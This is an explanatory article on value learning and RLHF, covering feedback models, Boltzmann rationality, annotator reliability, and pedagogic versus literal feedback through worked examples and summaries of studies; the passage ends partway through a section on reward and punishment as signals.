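# Inferring the Reasons Behind Human Feedback in Value Learning

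## How a learner gets from a label to a value

Value learning is the area of machine learning and AI safety research that studies systems that infer what people want from evidence, instead of following a goal written by a programmer. The evidence is usually feedback. Someone rates an answer, picks the better of two, corrects a robot's movement or demonstrates a task, and the system adjusts its estimate of what that person wants. Anyone who gives feedback is an annotator, and each piece of feedback is a label.

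A label records what an annotator did but not why. She may have picked an answer because she liked it, because she thought other people needed it, because it looked right at a glance, or because the form required an answer. A system cannot learn anything about her values until its designers assume something about her reasons. They usually express that assumption as a single formula, which they choose before collecting any labels.

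### Reward functions and the methods that learn them

A reward function assigns each outcome or behaviour a number for how good it is. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and gradually settles on a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects as much reward as possible. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives a harder example, a robot scrambling an egg. The designer would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensors, and a rough approximation often leads to behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted.

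One way around this is inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell (2000) defined in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. If a driver takes the longer road every morning, the task is to find reward functions under which the longer road is optimal. Many reward functions generally fit, including the trivial one that gives every road the same reward.

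People can sometimes recognise good behaviour that they cannot demonstrate, so Christiano and colleagues asked them to compare examples instead. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and said which clip was better, taking three to five seconds on average. One neural network learned to predict their choices, and a second learned to act in ways the first predicted they would prefer. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had a ready-made reward function.

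This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the network that predicts the choices is called the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the version that developers use for language models. Developers first train the model to imitate answers that people have written. They then collect comparisons between pairs of the model's own answers and fit a reward model to them. The reward model is typically a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single score. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the separate reward model and fit the language model directly to the comparisons.

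Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces RLHF to economics, philosophy and optimal control, and notes that RLHF papers seldom mention inverse reinforcement learning, although the two problems are closely related. Lambert also points out that "value" has two meanings in this literature: a numerical estimate of future reward, and a moral or ethical principle. The goal of value learning is to learn something like the second, which is usually represented formally as a reward function.

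### Turning a feedback model around

What the methods share is an inference from effect to cause. A feedback model is the assumed probability that an annotator gives a certain label if a certain reward function is the true one. It runs from values to behaviour. The learner needs to go the other way, and Bayes' rule supplies the step:

P(reward | label) ∝ P(label | reward) × P(reward)

On the right, P(reward) is the prior, the plausibility of each reward function before the label arrived, and P(label | reward) is the feedback model. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one gives the posterior, the plausibility of each reward function after the label arrived.

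Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) infers a reward function by combining a prior with a feedback model, which links the expert's behaviour to the reward. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that this gives a spread of likely reward functions instead of a single guess. The method also doesn't require a perfect demonstrator. Current work, such as *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still starts from a prior and a feedback model. The probabilities of how the environment responds to an action cancel out of the calculation because they appear in both the numerator and the denominator. The data can therefore change the estimate only through the feedback model, so a mistake in that model affects everything the learner takes from the data.

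Most RLHF systems search for the reward function that makes the collected labels most probable, rather than computing a full posterior. That function is where the posterior would peak if the prior were flat. Christiano and colleagues added a penalty on large network weights, which works much like a mild prior.

The same scheme covers feedback that does not look like a choice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) follows earlier work by Jeon and colleagues in treating almost every kind of label as a choice from a set of possible labels. For example, a person watching a robot can press an emergency stop at any moment. Pressing it counts as choosing the robot's motion up to then, followed by standing still, over all the alternatives. Once the designer has specified the options and what each one stands for, a feedback model can assign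 them probabilities.

For comparisons, the usual feedback model is the one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, then

P(annotator picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal rewards, the formula gives a 50% chance that the annotator prefers answer A. A gap of 1 in A's favour raises this to 73%, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88%. A further parameter, the rationality coefficient, sets how reliable the annotator is, and the plain formula fixes it at 1. Chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other. Liu and colleagues stress that only differences in reward matter. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer changes none of the probabilities, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of reward.

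### One annotator, a hundred comparisons

Suppose an annotator compares 100 pairs of chatbot answers to factual questions. In each pair, one answer is confident and contains a hidden error, while the other is hedged and correct. She picks the confident answer 70 times.

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a finding by Hosking and colleagues that people judging language models tend to favour assertiveness over factuality, because factuality is hard to check without outside help. People do sometimes choose the more accurate answer. Liu and colleagues reproduce a comparison from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models, in which someone asked who the president of South Africa was. The annotator rejected the bare answer "Jacob Zuma" in favour of a long one that named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. Anyone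 who followed the news could easily spot that error, whereas the errors in the invented example are not easy to spot.

If the learner treats her 70 choices as noisy reports of what she values, it can estimate the gap with the Bradley–Terry formula. The gap that makes a 70% rate most probable is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 in favour of the confident answer. A normal prior with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 would lower the estimate only slightly, to about 0.81.

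Now suppose that 40 of the 100 labels were coin flips, made when she was bored or could not decide. Those would split about 20 to 20. Of the 60 choices she meant, 50 (83%) went to the confident answer, so the gap becomes ln(50/10), or about 1.61. Assuming some answers are random is an established practice. Christiano and colleagues built a 10% chance of a uniformly random response into their feedback model because people make some mistakes however large the difference between the options. If 10% of her answers were random, the same 70 choices would imply a gap of about 0.96.

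The size of the gap affects how strongly training favours the confident answer. In the standard set-up that Liu and colleagues describe, the language model maximises its expected score minus a penalty, weighted by τ, for departing from its starting point. The best policy under that objective multiplies the original odds of the confident answer by exp(gap/τ). With τ at 1, a gap of 0.85 multiplies the odds by 2.3 and a gap of 1.61 multiplies them by 5. With τ at 0.1, the factors are about 4,800 and 9.8 million, but both policies then give the confident answer almost every time.

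A third reading can reverse which answer is better for her. Let c be the reward she attaches to confidence and a the reward she attaches to accuracy, so the confident answer is better for her by c − a. If she noticed the errors, her choices imply that c − a is about 0.85, and she seems to care more about confidence than accuracy. If she could not see the errors, the two answers looked equally accurate to her, and her choices depended only on c. In that case c is about 0.85, and a does not appear in the feedback model. The labels then carry no information about a, so Bayes' rule leaves the prior over a unchanged, provided the prior treated c and a as independent. If a is 3, the hedged answer is better by 2.15, and a system trained on the first reading has learned the opposite of what she wants.

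Ordinary error bars don't account for this. On the noisy-choice reading, 100 comparisons put the gap between roughly 0.4 and 1.3 with 95% confidence, which already excludes the coin-flip estimate of 1.61. Ten thousand comparisons with the same 70% rate would narrow the range to within about 0.04 of 0.85. The learner would be more certain of the gap but would know no more about why she chose as she did, because all three readings predict the same 70 choices in 100. Researchers have since proved the general result that behaviour underdetermines values.

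### The inversion problem

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, describe the same difficulty across machine learning. They say an inversion problem arises when the goal concerns a mental state that the behavioural data do not measure directly. Their running example is an imaginary smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders accordingly. The owner cannot resist Doritos and used to cope by buying only small bags. Because the bags empty quickly, the pantry orders bigger ones, and then more of them. It predicts the owner's eating very well, but the owner would be glad to get rid of it.

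Kleinberg and colleagues compare interpreting behaviour to interpreting sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long a sound takes to return, and converting that time into a distance requires a physical model of how sound travels through water of a given temperature, pressure and salinity. Interpreting behaviour likewise requires a psychological model, but this is easier to forget because a click or a diagnosis seems meaningful already. For instance, software trained on radiologists' reports learns to predict what a radiologist will say about an x-ray, whereas the hospital wants the radiologist's considered judgement. Kleinberg and colleagues cite studies suggesting that errors may be up to 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the start, and they know of no such system that takes fatigue into account.

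The pantry example is invented, and the radiology case is largely an argument by analogy. Kleinberg and colleagues concede that there is little direct evidence of harm from automated expertise. Their best evidence comes from an audit of Facebook. The news feed, which ranked posts by predicted engagement, placed posts by friends of another race lower, even though the same users said they valued those posts equally. Facebook's algorithm for suggesting new friends showed no such pattern, which Kleinberg and colleagues attribute to people choosing friends more deliberately than they scroll. The two products differ in other ways too, so the contrast alone doesn't establish the cause, but time pressure also seemed to increase the bias in a laboratory experiment.

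A reward model is open to the same confusion. Developers can check how well it predicts labels left out of its training data, but this tests only prediction. In the example above, a model that gives the confident answer a 70% chance passes perfectly, whether or not the annotator saw the errors. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that more data alone cannot solve an inversion problem. They also don't think the target is perfectly clear. They use "preferences" to mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, and they doubt that anyone could ever measure true preferences.

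A partly correct account of why people behave as they do can be useful, provided it is the right account for the case. Search engines once treated a click as a sign that a result was good, until eye-tracking studies confirmed that people click on results near the top partly because of their position. Correcting for position improved the rankings, even though the correction accounted for only one small part of what goes on in a searcher's mind.

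The literature offers six possible explanations for why the annotator chose 70 confident answers. She may have been choosing the answer she valued more, with occasional slips. She may have been picking whichever label would best teach the system to commit to an answer. She may have set her own taste aside and judged what would be good for the chatbot's users. She may have valued the confident answer as a means, expecting that a reader would act on it and solve a problem, in which case her label mixes her values with her forecast. She may have reported which answer looked better, with no way of knowing that one of them was wrong. Or the 70 choices may not express any single preference, if she changed her criteria from pair to pair, answered some at random, or had no opinion until someone asked.

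## The label as a noisy choice of what the annotator values

The annotator may have picked the confident answer 70 times because she valued it more, and the hedged answer 30 times by mistake. Researchers call this explanation noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones and that their errors are random. It is the default model of imperfect choice in reinforcement learning, and the Bradley–Terry model is its two-option case. It doesn't require that annotators calculate anything, only that they mostly get large differences right and make most of their mistakes between options of similar value.

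For an annotator choosing from a set of options, the general formula is

P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

Here r(c) is the reward of option c, the sum runs over every option c′ in the set, and β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the annotator picks at random. As β rises, she picks the best option more often. Between two answers whose rewards differ by 1, she picks the better one 62% of the time at β = 0.5, 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3.

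### Where the exponential comes from

The formula goes back to R. Duncan Luce, who proposed in 1959 that the odds of choosing A over B should not depend on which other options are available, a condition known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, restates the argument that derives the exponential from this condition. Suppose the odds of A over B are a function f of the difference in their rewards. The odds of A over B times the odds of B over C must equal the odds of A over C, so f(d₁) × f(d₂) = f(d₁ + d₂), where d₁ and d₂ are the reward differences for the first two pairs. If f also rises with the difference, it must be exp(β × d) for some positive β.

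Luce wanted to describe human choice, while Pitis uses the condition to argue about how an artificial agent should choose, and accepts that it fails when options resemble each other. For example, an annotator torn between a long answer and a short one might pick each half the time. If we add a copy of the long answer with one comma moved, the formula gives each of the three answers a third of the choices, so the combined share of the long answers rises from a half to two thirds. A real annotator would presumably still split her choices evenly between long and short.

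Pairwise comparisons avoid this problem because the annotator never sees three answers at once. But the proof requires three options. With two, as Pitis notes, any increasing function of the difference in rewards satisfies the condition. A designer who collects only pairs can use Luce's result to justify the exact shape of the curve only by assuming that annotators would follow the same rule when choosing among more options.

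Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the Boltzmann formula from a different starting point, Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, settling for an option that is good enough instead of finding the best one. Suppose a modeller knows only that the annotator falls short of the best available reward by some amount ε on average. Many patterns of choice fit that description. The principle of maximum entropy is to pick the most spread-out one, because any other would assume information that the modeller doesn't have. That pattern is given by the Boltzmann formula. Each ε corresponds to exactly one β, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β.

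For example, suppose three answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and an annotator's average shortfall is 0.5. She might pick the best answer three times in four and the worst otherwise, or split her choices evenly between the top two. Under the maximum-entropy pattern, she picks the three answers 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6% of the time, which corresponds to a β of about 0.83.

This derivation justifies the assumption for a modeller who doesn't know how annotators err. It isn't evidence that people's errors take this form, and a modeller who knows that annotators are drawn to confident prose has a reason to use that knowledge. The derivation also covers one set of options at a time, so using the same β for every comparison is a further assumption. An annotator with a constant β does not have a constant standard of "good enough", since at β = 1 the average shortfall is 0.27 when two answers differ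 by 1 and 0.07 when they differ by 4.

### Reading a push or a switch-off as a choice

Jeon and colleagues mainly wanted to extend the formula to feedback that doesn't look like a choice, such as the emergency stop. For each kind of feedback, the designer specifies a choice set, which lists what the person could have done, and a grounding function, which maps each option to the robot behaviour whose reward goes into the formula.

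| Feedback | Choice set | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories shown | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have demonstrated | The trajectory itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new position with its endpoints fixed |
| Switch-off | Pressing the button, or doing nothing | The motion so far followed by standing still, or the whole planned motion |
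| Reward or punishment | Reward, or punishment | What the robot did, or what the person expected it to do |

The last row shows why grounding matters. Experiments have found that people reward and punish relative to their expectations, so a punishment is better read as evidence that the robot did worse than the person expected. A literal reading would take it to mean that the behaviour was bad.

What the learner infers depends on the rejected options as well as the chosen one. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that must reach a goal in a room with a rug. If a person compares two paths that both end at the goal and prefers the one that avoids the rug, the learner can rule out reward functions that favour walking on the rug, but it learns nothing about the goal. If the person demonstrates the same path instead, the learner can also rule out reward functions that make the goal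 undesirable, because the person could have demonstrated a path that never got there. But nobody observes the set of options behind a demonstration, and Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that guessing it wrong can make the inferences worse.

The shared formula also makes it easy to combine feedback. If a person demonstrates a task, later corrects the robot and finally switches it off, the learner multiplies the three probabilities, with a separate β for each kind of feedback. A designer can add a new kind of feedback by specifying a choice set and a grounding function, without a new theory of human behaviour. This flexibility is a large part of the practical case for noisy rationality.

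### Comparisons fix only β times the reward

In the formula, β and the reward appear only as a product, so doubling β and halving every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The learner inferred the gap of 0.85 from the 70 confident choices with β set to 1. If the annotator's β is 2, the gap is 0.42, and if it is 0.5, the gap is 1.69. More comparisons of the same kind cannot show which value of β is right. They cannot determine its sign either, because an annotator with a negative β, who tends to pick what she likes less, would give the same labels as someone with the opposite tastes and a positive β. Designers rule out a negative β by assumption.

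The scale of the reward often doesn't matter. A policy that maximises a reward also maximises twice that reward, and comparisons still determine the ratio between two reward differences, so the learner can find out that one difference matters three times as much to the annotator as another. The scale does matter when the reward is weighed against something else, such as the RLHF penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the learner assumes β is 1 when it is really 2, the learned rewards are twice as large as they should be, which has the same effect as halving τ, the weight on that penalty.

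Comparing two annotators' labels on the same pairs can show their relative reliability. Suppose one picks the better answer 70% of the time and the other 85%. Their log odds are 0.85 and 1.73, so the second annotator's β is about twice the first's. This holds only if both attach the same rewards to the answers; otherwise, the difference may come from their tastes.

### What mistakes reveal

A perfectly reliable annotator reveals which answer she prefers but not by how much. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) conclude that a learner should sometimes ask a less reliable annotator.

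Suppose answer A is better than answer B, and the learner knows the annotator's β but not whether the gap between the answers is 0.1 or 2. A perfect annotator picks A 100 times out of 100 in either case. An annotator with a β of 1 picks A about 52 times if the gap is 0.1 and about 88 times if it is 2, so the learner can infer the gap from how often she makes a mistake. An annotator with a β of 5 picks A about 62 times if the gap is 0.1, but if it is 2 she makes a mistake only once in about 22,000 comparisons. If she picked A 100 times in a row, the learner could infer that the gap is large, but could hardly distinguish a gap of 2 from a gap of 3.

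Liu and colleagues note that a comparison carries little information when its outcome is nearly certain. If the annotator picks the better answer with probability p and her β is known, a standard statistical measure of the information each label carries about the gap is proportional to β² × p × (1 − p). For any given gap, this is greatest when β times the gap is about 2.4, so the most informative annotator makes a mistake about one time in twelve.

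Barnett and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm that calculates, before each question, whose answer would most reduce the learner's expected error. They tested it with 21 simulated annotators whose β values ranged from 0 to 4, using 100 questions about restaurants that differed in cleanliness, spiciness and vegan options. It did better than always asking the most reliable annotator, asking one at random, or always asking one with a β of 1. The algorithm began with reliable annotators, whose answers quickly settle the direction of a preference, then moved to less reliable ones to find its size. They also proved that with enough random questions the learner's beliefs converge on the true reward function, provided every β is positive and finite. The simulated annotators all followed the formula exactly and shared one reward function, and the learner knew each one's β. If it didn't know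 them, it could infer only the relative sizes of gaps from the annotators' mistakes.

An annotator's response time can help show how strongly they prefer one answer, beyond what the choice itself shows. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for one answer builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold. The evidence builds up faster on average when the gap in reward between the answers is larger. With the paper's thresholds, the chance of each choice is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability. If each choice is scored as +1 or −1, the average choice divided by the average response time is proportional to the reward gap. Annotators also spend time reading, and longer answers take longer to read whatever their merits, so a designer would have to separate reading time from deciding time.

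### Measuring β and the cost of getting it wrong

Many systems set β to 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, asked whether measuring β is worthwhile. Their method starts with a calibration phase, in which the experimenter tells a person what to aim for and then collects their feedback. Because the reward function is known during this phase, the experimenter can estimate β separately from it by choosing the value that makes the feedback most probable.

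In simulated grid worlds, they fitted β using four calibration reward functions with five pieces of feedback each, then inferred an unknown reward function from five more pieces. When the simulated people followed the Boltzmann formula, the fitted β did about as well as the true one. It did much better than the default of 1 when the feedback was very noisy.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. If an annotator accidentally picks an answer whose reward is lower by 2, and the learner assumes a β of 1, that choice has a probability of 12% under the true reward function, so the learner's confidence in the truth falls but can recover. If the learner assumes a β of 5, the probability is about 1 in 22,000, and the learner almost rules out the truth. Underestimating β mainly leaves the learner unsure for longer. Ghosal and colleagues prove that if the annotator makes no mistakes,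 the true reward function remains among the best-fitting ones whatever β the learner assumes. They recommend erring on the low side when no good estimate of β is available.

The simulations also included people whose errors were systematic, which is a harder test for a model of random error. Some were myopic and gave too little weight to later rewards. Others attended mainly to the most intense moments, and others were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. Fitting β reduced the damage from myopia and from the focus on intense moments, but did not help with optimism. Even where it helped, the learner often did much worse than one that knew the exact bias.

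Ghosal and colleagues' results support the claim that a low β keeps the learner from trusting biased feedback too much, but doesn't capture the direction of the bias. Their own conclusion, that a noisily rational model with a fitted β can approximate many systematic biases, is broader than those results support. The fitted β for a myopic person stayed about the same across reward functions, so a value learned in calibration carried over. For optimistic people it varied much more. Under some strong biases, every candidate reward function fitted the behaviour about equally well, so no choice of β could have identified the right one.

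Seven people, aged 21 to 58, then took part in a user study. For each of five assigned reward functions, they gave five demonstrations with deliberately slippery controls and answered five comparisons. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to ask for.

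That choice also depends on β. Jeon and colleagues found demonstrations more useful early on and comparisons more useful later, but in that experiment they treated people as perfectly rational. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when β was low. A very noisy demonstrator picks almost at random from a huge set of paths, most of which reveal little. For a comparison, the learner can choose two paths that are informative to compare.

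Seven people working towards assigned goals are weak evidence about annotators who judge chatbots by their own standards. Someone can easily pretend that red squares are worth two points, but it is much harder to pretend to value candour a certain amount, and her error rate while pretending may differ from when she judges for herself. Ghosal and colleagues say that how to estimate β without calibrating it on people with assigned goals is an open question.

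### Letting β vary

Much of the later work keeps the formula but drops the single β. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, model annotators who differ in rationality, expertise and cost, and let the learner decide when and whom to ask. Liu and colleagues describe newer models in which β depends on the type of prompt or on the annotator's background, since someone may judge poems well and code badly.

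Other methods estimate reliability from disagreement. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates the reliability of each of 227 annotators in MultiPref, a dataset in which several people label each comparison. Even when the initial average reliability was set to 95% or 99%, a group of annotators ended up with clearly lower scores. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) alternates between estimating the correct labels and estimating each annotator's reliability, then uses the results to control how strongly each comparison affects training. Its second dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify annotators, so the method uses the position of each annotation as a rough substitute. In both methods, a low score means that an annotator disagrees with the emerging consensus, which may be because they were careless or because they judged carefully but have unusual values.

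Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for each comparison. A language model estimates the probability that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, such as the gambler's fallacy, and β falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as that probability rises. They tested this on training data they built, in which the biased answer was preferred to the correct one three times out of four. Without this training, the language model answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly. Training with a variable β raised this to 67.6%, while training with any fixed β lowered it to about 1.7%.

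Every fixed value of β failed because, under the formula, changing β for all comparisons at once only rescales the reward, so the answer that wins most of the labels still gets the higher reward. When β varies, one correct label can outweigh three biased ones if its β is more than three times as large as theirs. The method therefore depends on how well the judge recognises bias. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, and by at most one point for the four kinds on which it was close to guessing.

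Horter and colleagues simulated the biased labels from questions with known answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well the judge would do with real annotators and matters of taste. They acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer risks being paternalistic. They respond that they step in only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally.

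A still finer division gives each feature of an answer its own β. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) does this for robots, setting β to zero for any feature that a person ignores when answering a particular question. The same method can represent the annotator who could not see the errors in the confident answers by setting her β for accuracy to zero. But the robot sets these βs before it asks each question, so they are assumptions about what the person will notice. A wrong assumption would distort the learned values, like any other mistake in the feedback model.

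### Are annotators too varied for the formula?

Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* that models of feedback have to be personal, contextual and dynamic. A conscientious person may evaluate a system differently from a careless one, and an expert can judge situations that a novice cannot. A doctor checking medical advice is likely to be more careful than someone using a phone assistant. People also learn, tire and lose motivation during a session. Lindner and El-Assady report no experiments of their own, and they concede that realistic models would probably make learning harder than simple ones do.

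A defender of noisy rationality can accept all of these observations and reply that β can depend on the person, the prompt and the time. The model can also include learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) describes a person who follows the Boltzmann formula using her current estimate of the rewards, which may be wrong. The total error in her estimates grows more slowly than the number of choices she makes, so her average error shrinks towards zero and her later choices become a better guide to her values. This covers someone who is discovering stable preferences, but not someone whose preferences keep changing. The defender can also point out that each added detail must be estimated from a limited number of labels, and that fitting a single number removed some of the harm in Ghosal and colleagues' experiments.

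The reply works for differences in reliability but not for consistent errors. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) points out that if the formula cannot explain what people do when their reward is known, it cannot recover an unknown reward from what they do. The paper proposes a model that treats a person's whole policy as random, instead of each action separately, which allows for someone repeatedly making the same kind of mistake. This model predicted human behaviour better than the standard formula in experiments on prediction and human-AI collaboration, but those experiments did not test whether it would learn rewards better.

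As long as β is positive, an annotator picks the better of two answers more than half the time, even if the value of β varies between people or prompts. If the hedged answers would serve the annotator in the running example better, but she chose the confident ones 70 times out of 100, random error is a very unlikely explanation. The designer would need a different explanation of her choices.

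## The label as a lesson for the learner

Alternatively, the annotator may have been teaching. Suppose she likes the confident answers only slightly more, and would pick them 60 times in 100 if she were reporting her taste. But she has noticed that the chatbot hedges almost everything, and she suspects that her labels will have only a weak effect on training. So she exaggerates and picks the confident answers 70 times in 100. A learner that treats her choices as reports of her taste infers a gap of 0.85, about twice the true gap of 0.41.

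Feedback is pedagogic when a person chooses it for what it will teach the learner, and literal when she gives it without considering what the learner will infer. Learners can also be literal or pedagogic, depending on which kind of feedback they assume they are getting. A pedagogic learner could correct for the exaggeration, but if the annotator was being literal, the same correction would halve a preference she had reported accurately.

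### A game in which only the human knows the reward

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why people would teach. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to do it, and it would be better to explain the steps and show the robot where the spare supplies are. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, however, assumes that a person performs the task as efficiently as she would if nobody were learning from her.

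In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a human and a robot play a game. The game has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function with a parameter θ that stands for what the human wants. At the start, the human observes θ, while the robot has only a prior over its possible values. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions, observe each other's action and receive the same reward. For example, in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a human and a robot cook together, only the human knows which dish she wants, and both receive a reward of 1 if they make it.

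The human teaches and the robot learns only because a robot that knows θ earns more reward for both of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best pair of policies need depend only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. The human therefore chooses her actions partly for their effect on that belief.

They illustrate this with a human and a robot making office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ, which is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. If the human ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects her to ignore it infers that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot infers that she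 values both kinds equally and makes 50 of each. Those are worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

With this robot, she does better by making one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. If she ignored the robot, she would make one of each only when θ was exactly 0.5. The robot's assumption that people don't teach therefore gives her a reason to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that help the robot learn quickly, rather than ones that earn the most reward.

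They also simulated a robot learning to navigate a grid, using 500 randomly chosen reward functions in each condition. An expert demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. An instructive demonstrator took a path that also passed through other rewarding areas, and the robot then earned more reward on its own. Instructive demonstrations worked best when the robot assumed the human was moderately noisy. If it expected perfect behaviour, many reward functions predicted the same path, so the human could not show which one was hers.

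The game shows that people have a reason to teach, but it doesn't show that real people do. The simulated teachers knew exactly how the robot would learn, which real people rarely know. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that people may find it easier to perform a task nearly optimally than to teach it optimally, because a teacher has to think about the robot's learning as well as the task. The optimal pair of policies also requires both players to agree on their strategies in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say is clearly infeasible in practice.

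### Showing versus doing

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, tested whether people demonstrate a task differently when they are teaching it. In their model, the teacher imagines an observer who watches a path and uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal, assuming that the demonstrator is simply doing the task. The teacher then favours paths that would lead this observer to the right goal:

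P(teacher shows path j | goal) = P(observer infers goal | j)^α / Σ P(observer infers goal | j′)^α

The sum runs over every available path j′, and the sharpness parameter α sets how strongly the teacher favours the most informative paths. This is the Boltzmann formula with the logarithm of the observer's belief in place of the reward and α in place of β.

Suppose there are two equally likely goals, X and Y. Someone who is simply doing the task takes a path shared by both goals with probability 0.6 and a path unique to their goal with probability 0.4. An observer who sees the shared path gives each goal a probability of 0.5. If she sees the path unique to X, she is certain that the goal is X. A teacher whose goal is X therefore takes the unique path with probability 1/(1 + 0.5), or 2/3, when α is 1, and with probability 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, when α is 2.

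If the observer guesses whenever she sees the shared path, she identifies the goal 70% of the time when the demonstrator is just doing the task and 83% when the demonstrator is teaching with α at 1. She doesn't need to know she is being taught. Even if she knew, the shared path would be equally likely under both goals, so she would still have to guess when she saw it.

In the first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. Others, the teachers, earned a bonus based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. For two of the goals, the model predicted that teachers would favour a route that was harder to mistake for a route to another goal. Teachers took such a route in an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for the other group, even though reaching the goal would have identified it anyway.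 The model predicted no difference for the third goal, but teachers swerved more often on the way to it. Ho and colleagues suggest that they may have been trying to make their direction clearer.

The second experiment had 58 participants and used tiles in three colours. Participants knew which colours were safe and which lost them two points. The teachers kept the points they earned themselves and also received the points of a learner who would watch their path and then face a different grid. They visited a wider variety of safe colours than the other group and returned to an earlier position more often, 1.38 times on average compared with 0.10. A standard learning algorithm, which assumed that nobody was teaching, inferred the values of the tiles more accurately from the teachers' paths than from the other group's.

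Even with their detours, the teachers earned about as many points from their own moves as the other group did. The experiment therefore shows that people teach when doing so doesn't lower their reward, but not whether they would sacrifice reward to teach, as the human does in the paperclip example.

### Praise as a signal

People also teach by praising and punishing. A dog could treat a biscuit as something to collect, or as a sign that it has just done the right thing. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to tell which kind of learner people have in mind.

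Suppose an owner wants her dog to walk along a path to the house and gives it a biscuit for every step in the right direction. A dog that takes the biscuits as signs of which way to go will learn the route, but one that wants as many biscuits as possible will walk back and forth along the path and never go in. Ho and colleagues call a loop that earns more reward than punishment a positive reward cycle. Someone using biscuits as incentives would avoid creating such a cycle, or remove it by giving fewer biscuits or punishing steps backwards.

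In the first experiment, 39 people gave feedback on 24 separate moves by virtual dogs that were meant to stay on the path and out of the garden. The scale ran from a mild shock to a few treats. Thirty-six participants gave feedback that contained at least one positive reward cycle. This count relied partly on their answers about which combinations of rewards and punishments a dog would accept. Fifteen of the 39 mostly marked moves as right or wrong. Another 16 rewarded steps onto the path even when the dog was going the wrong way, which neither hypothesis predicted.

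People might create such cycles at first and remove them once a dog had learned the task. Ho and colleagues therefore had participants train a single dog that improved over several simulated days, regardless of their feedback. After two perfect days, a six-step loop through the garden still earned the dog a net reward. In a longer version with seven perfect days, the average net reward for this loop was no longer distinguishable from zero, although participants still rewarded the correct steps.

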